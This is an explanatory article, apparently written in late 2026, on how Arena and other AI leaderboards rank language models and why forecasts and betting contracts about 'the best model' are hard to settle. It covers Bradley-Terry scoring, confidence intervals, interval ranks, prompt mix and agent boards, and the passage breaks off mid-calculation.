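# How leaderboards decide which AI model is best on a given date, and why forecasts about it are hard to settle

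## What a leaderboard measures and what "the best model" can mean

A language model is a computer program, trained on very large amounts of text, that produces written answers to written requests, called prompts. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. Developers release new versions every few months, and buyers, investors, journalists and people who bet on the industry want to know which model is best. Many of them check a leaderboard, a public table that ranks models by a score. The score may come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks with a rule for marking the answers, or from large numbers of people who compared answers and chose the ones they liked.

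The best-known ranking based on people's choices is on Arena, a public website that researchers at the University of California, Berkeley opened in 2023 as Chatbot Arena and later renamed LMArena. Its text leaderboard, which ranks models overall on text conversations, matters outside the industry too, because most betting contracts on "the best AI model" pay out according to who ranks first there at a stated hour. There are three common ways for a model to reach first place, and how informative that position is depends on which one applies.

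### Votes, indexes and launch claims

On Arena, a visitor types a prompt and receives answers from two unnamed models. The visitor casts a preference vote for the better answer, and only then does the site show the models' names. According to Arena's *FAQ*, votes cast after the names appear do not count towards the ranking. Arena feeds the rest into a Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model that turns pairwise wins and losses into one strength score per competitor. Arena adopted this method because it needs no answer key. In *Chatbot Arena*, the post that presented the site's first results, Zheng, Sheng and colleagues (2023) argued that humans have to compare the replies because people ask assistants open-ended questions and it is very hard to write a program that grades the answers. In a later paper also titled *Chatbot Arena*, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) stressed the value of live,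 fresh questions, which developers cannot train a model on in advance.

A vote records what one person liked, and that person may not have checked whether the answer was true. Length, tidy headings and a friendly tone can win votes even when they add no accuracy. The voters are whoever visits the site, asking whatever they want that day. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2026) concludes that such leaderboards seem to measure "the persuasiveness of outputs to typical users on typical queries". The essay is not a neutral source, since it argues that general machine intelligence is mathematically impossible, and a flawed ranking does nothing to support that thesis. Its narrower point about leaderboards is roughly right, though "persuasiveness" is a little unfair. When someone asks for a wedding toast, what they like is pretty close to what a leaderboard should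 measure, but it is a much poorer guide when they ask about a drug dose.

A composite index instead combines each model's results on several benchmarks into a single number. Where a benchmark has an answer key, a wrong answer scores nothing, however appealing it is. The errors come from the tests themselves. Questions that circulate on the web can end up in a model's training data, so that the model reproduces a solution instead of working one out, which researchers call contamination. Some tests are also faulty. SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repair tasks, became a standard figure at model launches, with top systems near 80%. In February 2026, as Landgrebe and Smith recount, OpenAI announced that it would stop reporting the figure. Its staff had audited 138 tasks that a strong model had failed to solve consistently and found material flaws in 59.4% of them (82 tasks), including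 tests that rejected working solutions. Models from several developers could also reproduce some of the reference solutions. Because the auditors had picked out suspicious cases, the share of flawed tasks in the whole set is probably much lower, but 82 flawed tasks are enough to decide the order of leading models that are a point or two apart. The faults of every test carry over into the index, and even if all the tests are sound, the choice of tests and weights can change which model leads.

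The third route is the developer's own announcement. Developers usually release a new model with a table of benchmark scores in which it leads on most of the tests. The developer chooses the tests, the rival models and the settings under which each model runs. The table can mislead even if every number in it is correct, because the developer can leave out a test on which the model did badly or a rival that came out the week before. Outsiders can seldom check any of this on launch day, when the claim to be best gets most of its attention.

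The measure that developers care about most is also the one most likely to become unreliable. According to Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. If a laboratory gains customers by ranking first on Arena or on a benchmark, it has a reason to train its model for the tastes of Arena's voters or for that benchmark. Some of that training will make the model better in general, but readers can't tell how much from the score alone.

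### Arena's history and its customers

Chatbot Arena began at Berkeley as a project of LMSYS, a research collective. Its first leaderboard, in May 2023, ranked nine models using 4,700 votes from about a week of use. The project outgrew LMSYS and moved to its own site, lmarena.ai, in September 2024 (LMSYS, *Announcing a New Site for Chatbot Arena*, 2024). In April 2025 the founders turned it into a company, legally named Arena Intelligence Inc. according to SiliconANGLE's *AI evaluation platform LMArena is becoming a real startup* (2025). LMArena acknowledged in the founders' announcement that it had not fully worked out a business model, but it expected AI companies to want neutral evaluation.

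In May 2025 LMArena announced $100 million in seed funding, led by the venture firm a16z and by UC Investments, which invests for the University of California. In January 2026 it raised another $150 million, and later that month it dropped the "LM" from its name, saying the platform had outgrown the letters. By then it covered images, video and web design as well as text. In its latest round, in October 2026, Arena raised $200 million at a valuation of $3.1 billion, up from $1.7 billion in January. Lightspeed Venture Partners and Khosla Ventures led the round. HedgeCo.Net's *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026) and Forbes Greece's *Arena* (2026) both give the $3.1 billion valuation.

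Arena's revenue comes largely from the companies it ranks. In September 2025 it began selling AI Evaluations, a service that gives model laboratories, other businesses and developers detailed analyses of how their models fare with Arena's users. Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*, reported in June that the service had reached $100 million in annualized revenue eight months after launch. Customers pay according to use, so the figure projects current spending over a year and does not represent guaranteed subscription income.

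This is an obvious conflict of interest. When LMArena launched the service, it promised to evaluate all models by the same method, give paying customers no preferential treatment, and keep the public leaderboard free. Those promises are hard to check from outside, and the code and data that Arena publishes are more helpful. *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, the policy page that sets out Arena's rules as of April 2026, links to the code that computes the ranking and says that Arena releases a fraction of its data. Anyone can therefore rerun the calculation on the published votes, but outsiders can't reproduce the full ranking because it also uses votes that Arena hasn't released. By June 2026 Arena counted more than 82 million votes in all.

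### What a question about the best model has to fix

"Which model is best?" has no answer until someone says what the model is for, as with vehicles. Arena publishes a dozen separate rankings, including text, web development, search, documents, image generation and video editing, as well as an overall table. Even within text, the order can depend on which requests users submit.

A small invented case shows how. Suppose voters prefer model A's answer in 55% of comparisons on coding, and model B's answer in 60% of comparisons on writing. If coding makes up 70% of the prompts, A's share of all votes is

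0.7 × 55% + 0.3 × 40% = 50.5%

and A stands first. If coding and writing are equally common, A's share is

0.5 × 55% + 0.5 × 40% = 47.5%

and B stands first. Neither model has changed and no voter has changed their mind. The only difference is the prompt mix, meaning the shares of different kinds of request among the prompts on which people compare the models.

The same arithmetic applies to groups of people. If teachers prefer one model and programmers another, the leader depends on how many of each vote. Bloomberg's *Scale Unveils New AI Model Leaderboard System to Rival LMArena* (2025) describes SEAL Showdown, a ranking built around this point by Scale AI, a company that labels data for AI developers. It has voters in more than 100 countries and gives separate results for different regions, professions and age groups. Scale contrasted its contributors with the technology enthusiasts who,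 it said, supply most of the votes elsewhere. That claim deserves some caution because Scale was selling a rival ranking, but a ranking by profession makes sense only if professions differ in what they prefer.

Developers sell the same model with different settings, and many leaderboards give each combination of model and settings, called a configuration, its own row. One such setting is reasoning effort, which controls how much work the model does on a problem before it answers. More effort tends to produce better answers on hard problems, but it takes longer and costs more. Arena also lets a developer choose the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's first message, so Arena's voters judge the model and those instructions together.

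A business that sends millions of requests a day may want the best model under a certain cost per request, which is often not the model at the top. Arena's score doesn't account for price. Arena does reserve the right to retire a model when several developers offer cheaper ones with strictly better scores, but the table doesn't show price.

Finally, any answer about which model is best needs a date. LMArena counted more than 400 new model evaluations between its funding rounds of May 2025 and January 2026, or nearly two a day. Many of those models had no chance of first place, and some were not yet public. At that rate, though, a statement about the best model becomes outdated within weeks.

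People who write forecasting questions have to settle all of this in advance. A forecasting question is a request for the probability of a future event, and a betting contract attaches money to the outcome. Both need resolution criteria, the written rules for which source, setting and time decide the result. For example, if the question is which company will have the best AI model at the end of December, the criteria might define the winner as the company whose model has the highest score on Arena's text leaderboard, in the default view, at noon Eastern Time on 31 December. Using that leaderboard means that Arena's visitors judge the models on text conversation, only configurations that Arena lists can win, and price doesn't count. Specifying the default view rules out any other way of adjusting the scores. Noon is the check time, when somebody reads the page.

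Two strangers can agree on the answer to such a question. But forecasters are then predicting which name will be at the top of a web page at a certain hour, which is not quite the headline question. They can judge the technology correctly and still get the answer wrong. The sample criteria also don't cover a tie or a site that is down at noon.

### The best listed model and the best existing one

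A leaderboard can rank only the models on it. The first Chatbot Arena table put Vicuna-13B first, though nobody at the time would have called it the best model in the world. LMSYS itself had made Vicuna by further training Meta's LLaMA, but people voted without seeing the models' names, so there is no need to suspect the votes. The table covered only nine models, all of which anybody could download. OpenAI's GPT-4 was already on sale, but Zheng and colleagues had added it to the voting too recently for it to appear in the table.

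Arena soon closed that gap by listing commercial models as well. The remaining gap is between models that the public can use and models that only their developers can use. Under Arena's rules of April 2026, a model qualifies for the leaderboard if its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) are open to download, or if people can reach it through a public service or a programming interface with published prices. A developer can also have a model listed shortly before its general release if it lets people use the model on Arena and publicly commits to a general release within two weeks. In each case, the model first needs enough votes for its rating to settle, at least 1,000 and usually more.

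Other unreleased models can still take part in the voting. Arena shows each one under a code name, collects votes, sends the results privately to the developer and then removes the model. Google, for instance, tested an image model as "Nano-Banana" before releasing it as Gemini 2.5 Flash Image in August 2025. By April 2025 Arena had tested about 400 public models and run more than 300 pre-release tests. A model that later goes on sale can enter the table under its real name, with a score that Arena marks as preliminary until enough new votes come in.

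The best listed model is often not the best model in existence. When a new release goes straight to first place, its developer already had it the day before, while the leaderboard showed another leader. The leading laboratories hold models stronger than those they sell, sometimes for months, while they test them, make them cheaper to run or decide whether to release them at all. These models don't appear on public leaderboards, so resolution criteria that name a leaderboard exclude them too. A laboratory could have the strongest model in existence on 31 December, and a forecasting contract could still resolve in favor of a competitor whose weaker model is listed.

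For a forecaster, release dates can therefore matter as much as ability. Arena gives the results of a code-named test only to the developer, so the developer's staff can learn how an upcoming model does with voters while everyone else betting on the leaderboard has to guess.

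## From votes to first place: Arena's text leaderboard in November 2026

In the week of 16 to 22 November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon ranked first on Arena's text leaderboard with 1527 points, seven more than Gemini 4 Argon, another Google model. The table shows the top ten from *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly copy of Arena's rankings by the Chinese technology site IT之家. The interval column shows the range that each score's plus-or-minus figure gives, and a rule explained below turns these ranges into the interval ranks. "High" and "Max" are settings for reasoning effort.

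| Place | Model | Developer | Score | Votes | Interval | Interval rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gemini 4 Carbon (High) | Google | 1527 ±10 | 4,262 | 1517–1537 | 1 |
| 2 | Gemini 4 Argon (High) | Google | 1520 ±5 | 27,193 | 1515–1525 | 1 |
| 3 | Gemini 4 Neon (High) | Google | 1513 ±9 | 5,555 | 1504–1522 | 1 |
| 4 | Muse Wonder (Max) | Meta | 1511 ±6 | 16,158 | 1505–1517 | 1 |
| 5 | Claude Opus 5.5 (High) | Anthropic | 1506 ±6 | 18,286 | 1500–1512 | 3 |
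| 6 | Claude Fable 5 (High) | Anthropic | 1504 ±4 | 45,315 | 1500–1508 | 3 |
| 7 | Claude Fable 5.2 (Max) | Anthropic | 1503 ±9 | 5,216 | 1494–1512 | 3 |
| 8 | Claude Opus 4.6 (High) | Anthropic | 1503 ±3 | 84,188 | 1500–1506 | 3 |
| 9 | Claude Fable 5.1 (Max) | Anthropic | 1503 ±5 | 22,408 | 1498–1508 | 3 |
| 10 | Claude Opus 4.7 (High) | Anthropic | 1501 ±4 | 64,074 | 1497–1505 | 3 |

Carbon, the leader, had the fewest votes of the ten. Arena (2026) counted 9,241,799 votes and 427 models on the whole text leaderboard on 22 November, so Carbon had taken part in about one in every 2,000 votes.

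### How a vote gets into the count

Arena calls each comparison of two answers a battle, and it draws the two models at random within limits. Under Arena's April 2026 policy, every battle includes at least one publicly available model, and at least a fifth of battles are between public models only. Public models are normally equally likely to be chosen, but Arena can show new and leading ones more often. It draws a new pair after each vote, even within the same chat, so a visitor who has just seen the models' names can't keep voting for a favorite.

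Some votes now come from people who didn't set out to compare models. In March 2026 Arena began turning 10% of its direct chats, in which a visitor talks to a single model, into battles. It has counted those votes since 12 May, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*. Arena found that these voters favored the answer on the left and models from the same developer as the one they had been talking to. It now estimates both biases and removes them from the scores. The new votes also shifted the mix of prompts toward longer and harder requests and more coding.

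Arena discards some votes before calculating anything. Since July 2025 it has looked for identical prompts submitted by many people and kept only a limited number of votes on the most frequent ones, which removes about 10% of all votes. Without this limit, a stock greeting or a popular riddle would count thousands of times. Arena also drops conversations in which the visitor tried to make a model reveal its identity. These were under 4% of votes when it tightened that filter. Since September 2025 it has also excluded users whose voting patterns look statistically abnormal.

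### The Bradley-Terry calculation

In the Bradley-Terry model, every competitor has a single strength. Daynauth, Clarke and colleagues (2025), in *Ranking Unraveled*, a comparison of ranking methods, give the standard formula. If a and b are the strengths of models A and B, then

P(A beats B) = e^a / (e^a + e^b)

Only the difference between a and b matters. Adding the same amount to every strength leaves all the predictions as they were.

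Arena can't observe the strengths, so it works backwards from the votes. It looks for the set of strengths that would make the recorded wins and losses most probable, a method called maximum likelihood. For each pair of models, the calculation forms the product

P(A beats B)^(wins of A over B) × P(B beats A)^(wins of B over A)

and then multiplies the products for all pairs together. The best strengths are the ones that make this total as large as possible. If A and B were the only models and A had won 510 of 1,000 votes, the answer would be the strengths that give A a 51% chance. With hundreds of models a computer has to search for the answer, but the principle is the same.

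Arena then multiplies the strengths by 400 and adds 1000, to bring them into the range of chess ratings. It calls the step purely cosmetic. For the result to match the chess scale, the strengths first have to be expressed in powers of ten instead of powers of e, and the formula becomes

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((score of B − score of A) / 400))

Carbon leads Argon by 7 points, so the exponent is −7/400 and Carbon has a 51.0% chance of being preferred. Its 24-point lead over Claude Opus 4.6, in eighth place, raises that chance to 53.4%, so about 53 of every 100 visitors comparing the two would be expected to prefer Carbon. Most visitors would struggle to notice such a small difference between first place and eighth in daily use.

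The formula also allows comparisons between models that were never paired in a vote. Suppose A wins 60% of its votes against C, and B wins 55% of its votes against C. A is then about 70 points above C and B about 35, so A is roughly 35 points above B and would be expected to win about 55% of votes against it. Much of the gap between Carbon and Argon probably comes from such indirect evidence, since Carbon had only 4,262 votes across all its opponents.

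Indirect evidence is reliable only if one number per model describes what voters like. If a model does unusually well against chatty rivals, for example, its score will depend on how many of them it meets. Arena partly corrects for uneven pairing by giving each battle less weight the more common that kind of battle is. It can also add terms to the formula for factors other than the models, which is how it applies style control and accounts for the two biases in converted direct chats.

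A visitor can also declare a tie. Arena counts a tie as half a win for each side, according to *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024), which proposes a different treatment. Carbon's 51% against Argon therefore includes half of their ties. If a third of their battles ended in ties, Carbon would win about 34.3% outright and Argon about 32.3%.

### Why Arena stopped using Elo

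People still call Arena's scores Elo ratings, after the system that chess uses. Arena did use Elo at first, and it switched to Bradley-Terry in December 2023, according to Michigan Engineering's *AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips*. The two systems share the formula for turning a gap in points into a chance of winning, but they arrive at the points differently. Elo changes both competitors' ratings after every game:

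new rating = old rating + k × (result − expected result)

The result is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss, and k is a number that someone has to choose. Earlier research on language models usually set it to 32. At that value, if Carbon (1527) lost one vote to Argon (1520), its rating would fall by 32 × 0.51, or about 16 points. Argon's would rise by the same amount, putting it 25 points ahead. With a smaller k, each vote changes the ratings less, but the final ratings still depend on the order of the votes, and recent votes count for more than old ones.

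This is reasonable for chess, where players improve and decline. A released language model normally doesn't change, so a vote from October is as informative about it as one from November. Bradley-Terry uses all the votes at once, in any order, and has no k to choose. According to Arena's note on its own extensions of both methods, scores updated after each vote can follow changes but never settle, while scores calculated from all the votes together do settle if the true values are fixed.

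Because Arena calculates all the scores jointly, a model's score can change even when nobody has voted on it. In the IT之家 table for the previous week, Carbon had 1526 points from 4,273 votes and Argon had 1522 points from 20,779. A week later, Carbon had gained a point even though its vote count had fallen by 11. Counts for several older models had also fallen slightly, presumably because Arena's filters had removed some votes. Argon had collected some 6,400 more votes and lost two points. Carbon's lead therefore grew from four points to seven, apparently without any new wins by Carbon.

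### How much uncertainty a seven-point lead carries

The plus-or-minus figures are 95% confidence intervals. If Arena reran the voting many times with the same models and the same kind of voters, about 95% of a given model's intervals would contain its true score.

Until July 2025 Arena found the intervals by bootstrapping, which meant recalculating the scores on many random samples of its votes and looking at how much they varied. It now uses a formula based on the central limit theorem, which gives nearly the same intervals with far less computing. *Arena-Rank*, LMArena's announcement of the open-source code behind the rankings, includes a small example with data from July 2025. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 1124.07 with a variance of 10.85. The square root of the variance is 3.29, and 1.96 times that is 6.46, so the interval ran from 1117.61 to 1130.53.

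For a model that wins about half its battles, the uncertainty in points is roughly 680 divided by the square root of its number of votes. This gives ±10.4 for Carbon's 4,262 votes, against a published ±10, and ±2.3 for Claude Opus 4.6's 84,188 votes, against a published ±3. The published intervals tend to be a bit wider than the formula gives for models with many votes, at least partly because weighting the battles adds uncertainty. Because of the square root, halving an interval takes four times as many votes. Claude Fable 5 had ±8 on 7,252 votes in the IT之家 table for early July 2026, and ±4 on 45,315 votes in November.

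Carbon leads Argon by 7 points. If the errors in the two scores are independent, the error in the difference is the square root of 10² + 5², or about 11. The lead is therefore 7 points, plus or minus 11, a range that easily includes zero. Even so, on the same assumptions, and with no other reason to favor either model, there is about an 89% chance that Carbon is the stronger of the two. To test this directly by measuring a 51% share of the votes to within one percentage point, Arena would need some 9,600 votes between these two models alone, more than twice as many as Carbon had received against all opponents.

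The intervals cover only random variation in who voted and what they voted on. They don't account for lasting changes in the kind of people who visit or what they ask, so a model's score can move by more than its interval when Arena changes the source of its votes.

### Four models with rank 1

Arena has used the intervals to decide which models to treat as level. The interval rank, which it used to label Rank (UB), is one plus the number of models whose whole interval lies above this model's interval. Arena gives the same thing as a formula:

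1 + the number of models whose lower end is above this model's upper end

The highest lower end in the table is Carbon's, at 1517. The upper ends of Carbon (1537), Argon (1525) and Neon (1522) are all above that, so all three models have an interval rank of 1. Claude Opus 5.5's upper end is 1512, which is below the lower ends of both Carbon and Argon (1515), so it has an interval rank of 3, and no model has a rank of 2.

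Muse Wonder narrowly shares rank 1. Its upper end and Carbon's lower end are both 1517, and Carbon's would have to be strictly higher to move Muse Wonder down. But the published figures are rounded, and the unrounded ones could put Muse Wonder at rank 2. Arena's page for 22 November gave Muse Wonder 1512 points, one more than IT之家 did, which would raise its upper end to 1518 and make rank 1 more secure. The page also gave Neon 1512, listing it at a higher effort setting. Arena still placed Neon third and Muse Wonder fourth.

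Arena's main column, Rank, now shows what Arena calls the raw rank instead of the interval rank. The raw rank is the order of the scores, with a different number for every model. Next to it is a rank spread, the best and worst positions that the intervals allow. The best position is the old interval rank, and the worst is one plus the number of other models whose upper end is above this model's lower end. On the rounded figures, Carbon's spread in November was 1 to 3 and Argon's was 1 to 4. Neon, which Arena listed third, had a spread of 1 to at least 10, so it might have belonged outside the top nine. Arena's March 2026 guide to the columns lists both the rank and the spread. Whether a contract uses the rank or the spread can determine whether it has one winner or a tie to break.

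At least two of the four models that share an interval rank can be told apart. Muse Wonder trails Carbon by 16 points, and the margin of error on that difference, calculated as before, is about 12. Carbon is therefore ahead with more than 95% confidence, even though the two models' intervals touch. Requiring separate intervals is a stricter test than checking the difference directly, so it produces too many ties.

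Arena's rule for ties is even looser. It treats two models as tied if their rank spreads overlap. Carbon could rank as low as third and Opus 5.5 as high as third, so they count as tied, even though every score in Carbon's interval is higher than every score in Opus 5.5's.

The interval rank also favors models with few votes. With 1,000 votes, the fewest that Arena accepts, the interval would be around ±22. A model that entered the November table with 1496 points on 1,000 votes would have had an upper end of 1518 and shared rank 1 with Carbon, which scored 31 points higher. If more votes had narrowed its interval without changing its score, the model would have dropped out of the tie. Sorting by score avoids this problem but doesn't account for uncertainty.

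### How a newcomer can lead

Sorting by score doesn't penalize a model for having few votes. This matters because new scores are noisy, and the highest of several noisy scores is usually too high. If five new models were all truly worth 1520 points, each with an interval of ±10, the highest score among them would average about 1526. The developer of the top-scoring model could then announce a lead over four models that are just as good.

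A more cautious table would sort by the lower end of each interval, which would hold back new models until their scores were more certain. In the week of 16 to 22 November, this would have left Carbon first, with 1517 to Argon's 1515. In the week before, it would have put Argon first, with 1517 to Carbon's 1516. Both models are Google's, so the leading company would have been the same either way, but a question about the leading model would have had a different answer.

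Debut scores seem to run slightly high, though the evidence is thin. *Gemini 4 系列包揽 Arena 文本榜前三* (杨, 2026), a report on the Chinese site DoNews, gives the debut scores of four models from this autumn. Opus 5.5 took first place in late September with 1509 points and held it for less than a week before Argon arrived with 1525. Muse Wonder entered with 1513 and Carbon with 1528. By the third week of November, all four scores had fallen by one to five points. Most of these changes are well within the margin of error, and Gemini 3.8 Flash rose from 1494 points when it entered the table in September, according to IT之家, to 1497 by mid-November.

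### When Arena lists a model, and on what terms

A public model needs at least 1,000 votes to be listed. Its developer can't cancel the test while Arena collects them, and Arena publishes the score whatever it is. The developer must also keep the model available through its API for at least 30 days after launch, or Arena removes it from the leaderboard.

Arena sets further conditions for listing models that visitors can use on the site before a general release. The developer has to confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. If the release doesn't follow within two weeks of the score, or the released model turns out to be different, Arena removes the entry, even if it is in first place, until it can test the public version.

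Carbon shows that these rules leave much room for interpretation. On 28 October 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) described it as rolling out to selected users and not yet publicly available, although it already had a standard price. Whether paid access for selected customers counts as general availability depends on how strictly Arena interprets its rule. Accounts also differ on the date of Carbon's debut. 杨 puts it on 29 October, while IT之家 first reported it in the table for 9 to 15 November. A forecaster who assumed a model would be listed on the day it was announced could be wrong by two weeks.

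Arena uses two labels to warn readers that a score is less settled than the others. It introduced one of them, "preliminary", in September 2025 for scores carried over from code-named tests. According to the Arena changelog, these scores may shift as prompts and votes change after the launch. Models with preliminary scores are still ranked, so one could in principle be first. Gemini 3.8 Flash, for example, was eighth in the overall table in September 2026 while it was still marked preliminary.

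Arena uses the label "AutoEval", which it announced on 30 July 2026, for scores based on automatic votes. It trained a reward model, a program that predicts which of two answers people will prefer, on millions of its users' votes. When a new model comes out, Arena takes real prompts from earlier battles, keeps one of the two original answers to each, and has the new model write the other. The reward model scores both answers, and Arena converts the difference into a probability that a person would prefer the new model's answer. These probabilities count as fractional votes in the usual calculation, alongside human votes on the other models. A score is ready in under an hour, and Arena updates it once enough people have voted.

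Arena checked the method on models released after April 2026, using a reward model trained only on earlier data. The automatic and human rankings had a correlation above 0.98. Between two models, AutoEval picked the better one more than 90% of the time when the true gap was over 10 points, and every time when it was over 15. These results are good for drawing up a shortlist but less helpful for picking a leader, because a high correlation across many models is easy to get when most of them are far apart. Carbon and Argon were only 7 points apart, and Arena reports those accuracy figures only for gaps over 10 points.

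### Whether another method would pick another leader

Other methods besides Bradley-Terry can turn votes into a ranking, and the choice of method can change the order. Daynauth and colleagues at the University of Michigan compared Bradley-Terry with Elo, Glicko and a Markov chain method. Glicko works like Elo but also tracks how uncertain each rating is, so a competitor with few games has less influence on the ratings of others. In the Markov chain method, imaginary walkers move from model to model, usually towards the winner of a randomly chosen contest, and the models where they spend the most time rank highest.

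The researchers used two sets of human votes. The first, from Chatbot Arena, had 244,978 comparisons of 57 models, spread very unevenly, from 954 to 30,416 per model. The second, SLAM, came from an earlier project by the same group and had 2,858 comparisons of 11 models, with 501 to 529 per model.

One test checked consistency: if voters mostly prefer A to B and B to C, the final ranking should put A above B and B above C. For the other test, the researchers calculated rankings from 75% of the votes and used them to predict how many contests each model would win in the remaining 25%. They scored the predictions with an F1 score, where 1 is perfect.

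| Method | Consistent triples, Arena | Consistent triples, SLAM | Prediction (F1), Arena | Prediction (F1), SLAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 77.29% | 56.67% | 0.82 | 0.87 |
| Elo | 68.24% | 52.5% | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Glicko | 56.54% | 53.33% | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Markov chain | 51.38% | 51.67% | 0.77 | 0.88 |

On the Arena votes, Bradley-Terry was clearly the most consistent method but only third at prediction. The SLAM results hardly separate the methods, because eleven models make at most 165 triples and Bradley-Terry's lead over Glicko is therefore only about five triples.

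Daynauth and colleagues traced Bradley-Terry's weaker predictions to models with lopsided win-loss records. GPT-4 Turbo had 12,288 wins and 3,979 losses in the Arena data, and Bradley-Terry overestimated its strength. Bradley-Terry's F1 score for that model was 0.82, compared with 0.95 for Elo and 0.96 for Glicko. Weighting the votes, as Arena does, made little difference in their tests.

Elo predicted best on the Arena data, but the researchers advise against it. Its results changed a lot with k, the best value of k was below the usual 32, and the ranking stayed unstable even when they averaged over more than 1,000 random orderings of the votes. They recommend Bradley-Terry for small datasets and for large ones with even coverage, and Glicko for large datasets with uneven coverage. By that advice, Arena should be using Glicko, because its coverage was still very uneven in November 2026,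 with about 20 votes on Claude Opus 4.6 for every vote on Carbon.

That recommendation probably matters little for first place on Arena. The study found overestimation for models that win three quarters of their battles, but the leaders in November were within a few points of one another, so they win barely more than half their battles against their closest rivals. Glicko's cautious rating of newcomers is more relevant. Jason Mars, one of the researchers, told Michigan Engineering that a model isn't necessarily the best because it "comes onto the scene and beats a grandmaster". But Arena could get most of the same effect by ranking models by the lower ends of its existing intervals.

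*A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* keeps the basic idea of Bradley-Terry and changes what the formula can express. Its starting point is that ties are too common to treat as an afterthought. They made up over a third of the Chatbot Arena data. Counting a tie as half a win makes it pull two scores together, but the resulting model can't predict how often ties will happen. A long-established alternative, the Rao-Kupper model, adds a threshold, written η (eta). A voter names a winner only if one answer seems better by more than the threshold:

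P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b − η))

The probability of a tie is what remains after subtracting the probabilities that A wins and that B wins. If A and B are equally strong and η is 0.69, each wins a third of the battles and the other third are ties. When η is zero, there are no ties and the formula reduces to Bradley-Terry. The paper also lets the threshold differ from pair to pair, because two models that write very similar answers should tie more often than two that are equally good in different ways.

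The paper's other extension adds a term for how the performances of different models vary together. Plain Bradley-Terry gives each model a single number and doesn't account for the tendency of models from the same family to succeed and fail on the same prompts. This could matter at the top of a table like November's, where three Gemini 4 models and six Claude models filled nine of the ten places. If a run of unusual prompts happened to suit Gemini, all three Gemini models would gain at once, and calculations that treat their errors as independent, including the 89% above, would be off. The code that LMArena released has neither extension. It fits the plain Bradley-Terry model, with optional terms for context such as style.

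## One week, different leaders: how prompts and voters change the order

During the week in November 2026 when Gemini 4 Carbon led Arena's text leaderboard, Claude Fable 5.2 was seventh on that board but led two of the site's others. On web development it had 1824 points, and Carbon was fourth with 1769, according to IT之家. Fable 5.2 also led the board for agents, which are models that use software tools to work through a task in many steps. It scored 27.4% there, and Claude Opus 5.5 was second with 19.1%.

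The order also changes within the text leaderboard, which Arena breaks down by kind of request. For software and IT questions, Carbon was first with 1549 points, and Fable 5.2 was not in the top 15. For creative writing, Fable 5.2 was first on 20 November with 1529 points, and Carbon was fourth with 1515. The last row of the table comes from Arena's *Coding Index* (2026), which covers only agent sessions about programming.

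| Ranking | Gemini 4 Carbon | Claude Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Text, overall | 1st | 7th |
| Text, software and IT | 1st | below 15th |
| Text, creative writing | 4th | 1st |
| Web development | 4th | 1st |
| Agents, coding | 7th | 1st |

Some of these differences are more certain than others. Carbon and Fable 5.2 were both new, with about 4,300 and 5,200 votes on the overall text leaderboard. If a sixth of those votes were on creative writing, the same share as for the board in general, Fable 5.2's 14-point lead over Carbon in that category has a margin of error of about 35 points. The 55-point gap on web development is more than twice its margin of error of about 22 points.

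### What people do on each board

On the web development board, a visitor asks for a website or web application, two unnamed models each build one, and the visitor votes for the better result. According to Epoch AI's *Text Arena (Coding)*, a model needs to make something appealing that also works as the user intended. The scores come from the same Bradley-Terry calculation as the text scores, but the two scales are separate, so Fable 5.2's 1824 for websites can't be compared with Carbon's 1527 for conversation.

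On the agent board, nobody compares two answers. The user sets a task, such as building a website or researching a topic in depth, and Arena gives the session to one model that it picks at random. The model can search the web, write files and run commands on a computer set aside for the purpose. Arena doesn't tell the user which model did the work. As Arena (2026) describes the current method, four signals from the session count equally:

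- task completion, or how often users confirm that the job is done
- praise versus complaint, or whether users' messages contain more of one than the other
- steerability, or how well the model follows users' corrections
- bash reliability, or how well the model avoids mistakes when it types commands (bash is a common command language)

For each signal, Arena then estimates

effect of a model = average result with that model − average result across all models

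In the second average, every model normally has equal weight, regardless of how many sessions it ran. Net improvement, the percentage in the table that IT之家 copied, is the plain average of a model's effects on the four signals. A model with effects of 12, 30, 18 and 8 points would have a net improvement of 17%. Because Arena assigns models at random, a model can't score higher by attracting easier jobs or more patient users. But the score is relative to the other models, so it can fall when a strong new model raises the average.

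The signals have changed several times. When Arena (2026) launched the board in June, it had a fifth signal, which penalized models for calling tools that don't exist. Arena redefined steerability on 30 September and the bash signal on 12 October, according to its changelog. It published the four-signal version on 18 November, midway through the week in question. Fable 5.2's 27.4% was probably calculated from all five signals, since IT之家's report for that week still gives rates of invented tool calls.

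The size of the lead depends heavily on which signals are counted. In IT之家's table for the week before, Fable 5.2 led Opus 5.5 by 11 points on net improvement and by 34 points on praise versus complaint. With five equally weighted signals, praise versus complaint alone would account for almost 7 of the 11 points. That figure is rough because the table has an obvious error, showing zero confirmed successes for the leading models.

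The agent coding index has a similar pattern. Fable 5.2 led it by 107 points on 22 November, but Claude Sonnet 5.5 was slightly ahead on task completion alone, with 1346 points to Fable 5.2's 1338. A typical coding task cost $33 and took an hour with Fable 5.2, compared with about $2 and 17 minutes with Carbon.

The same model, at the same effort setting, ranks first at coding as an agent but below fifteenth on software questions in text, probably because the two boards test different things. Text voters choose between two explanations or pieces of code, often without running anything. An agent's user gets a program that either works or doesn't, so a model that spends an hour testing its own work has an advantage that it wouldn't have in a chat. "Coding" is therefore too broad a category for deciding which model is best.

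### How much the prompt mix can move a lead

Suppose voters prefer model A to model B on 56% of everyday prompts but only 42% of coding prompts. If c is the share of coding prompts, A's share of all votes is

56% × (1 − c) + 42% × c = 56% − 14% × c

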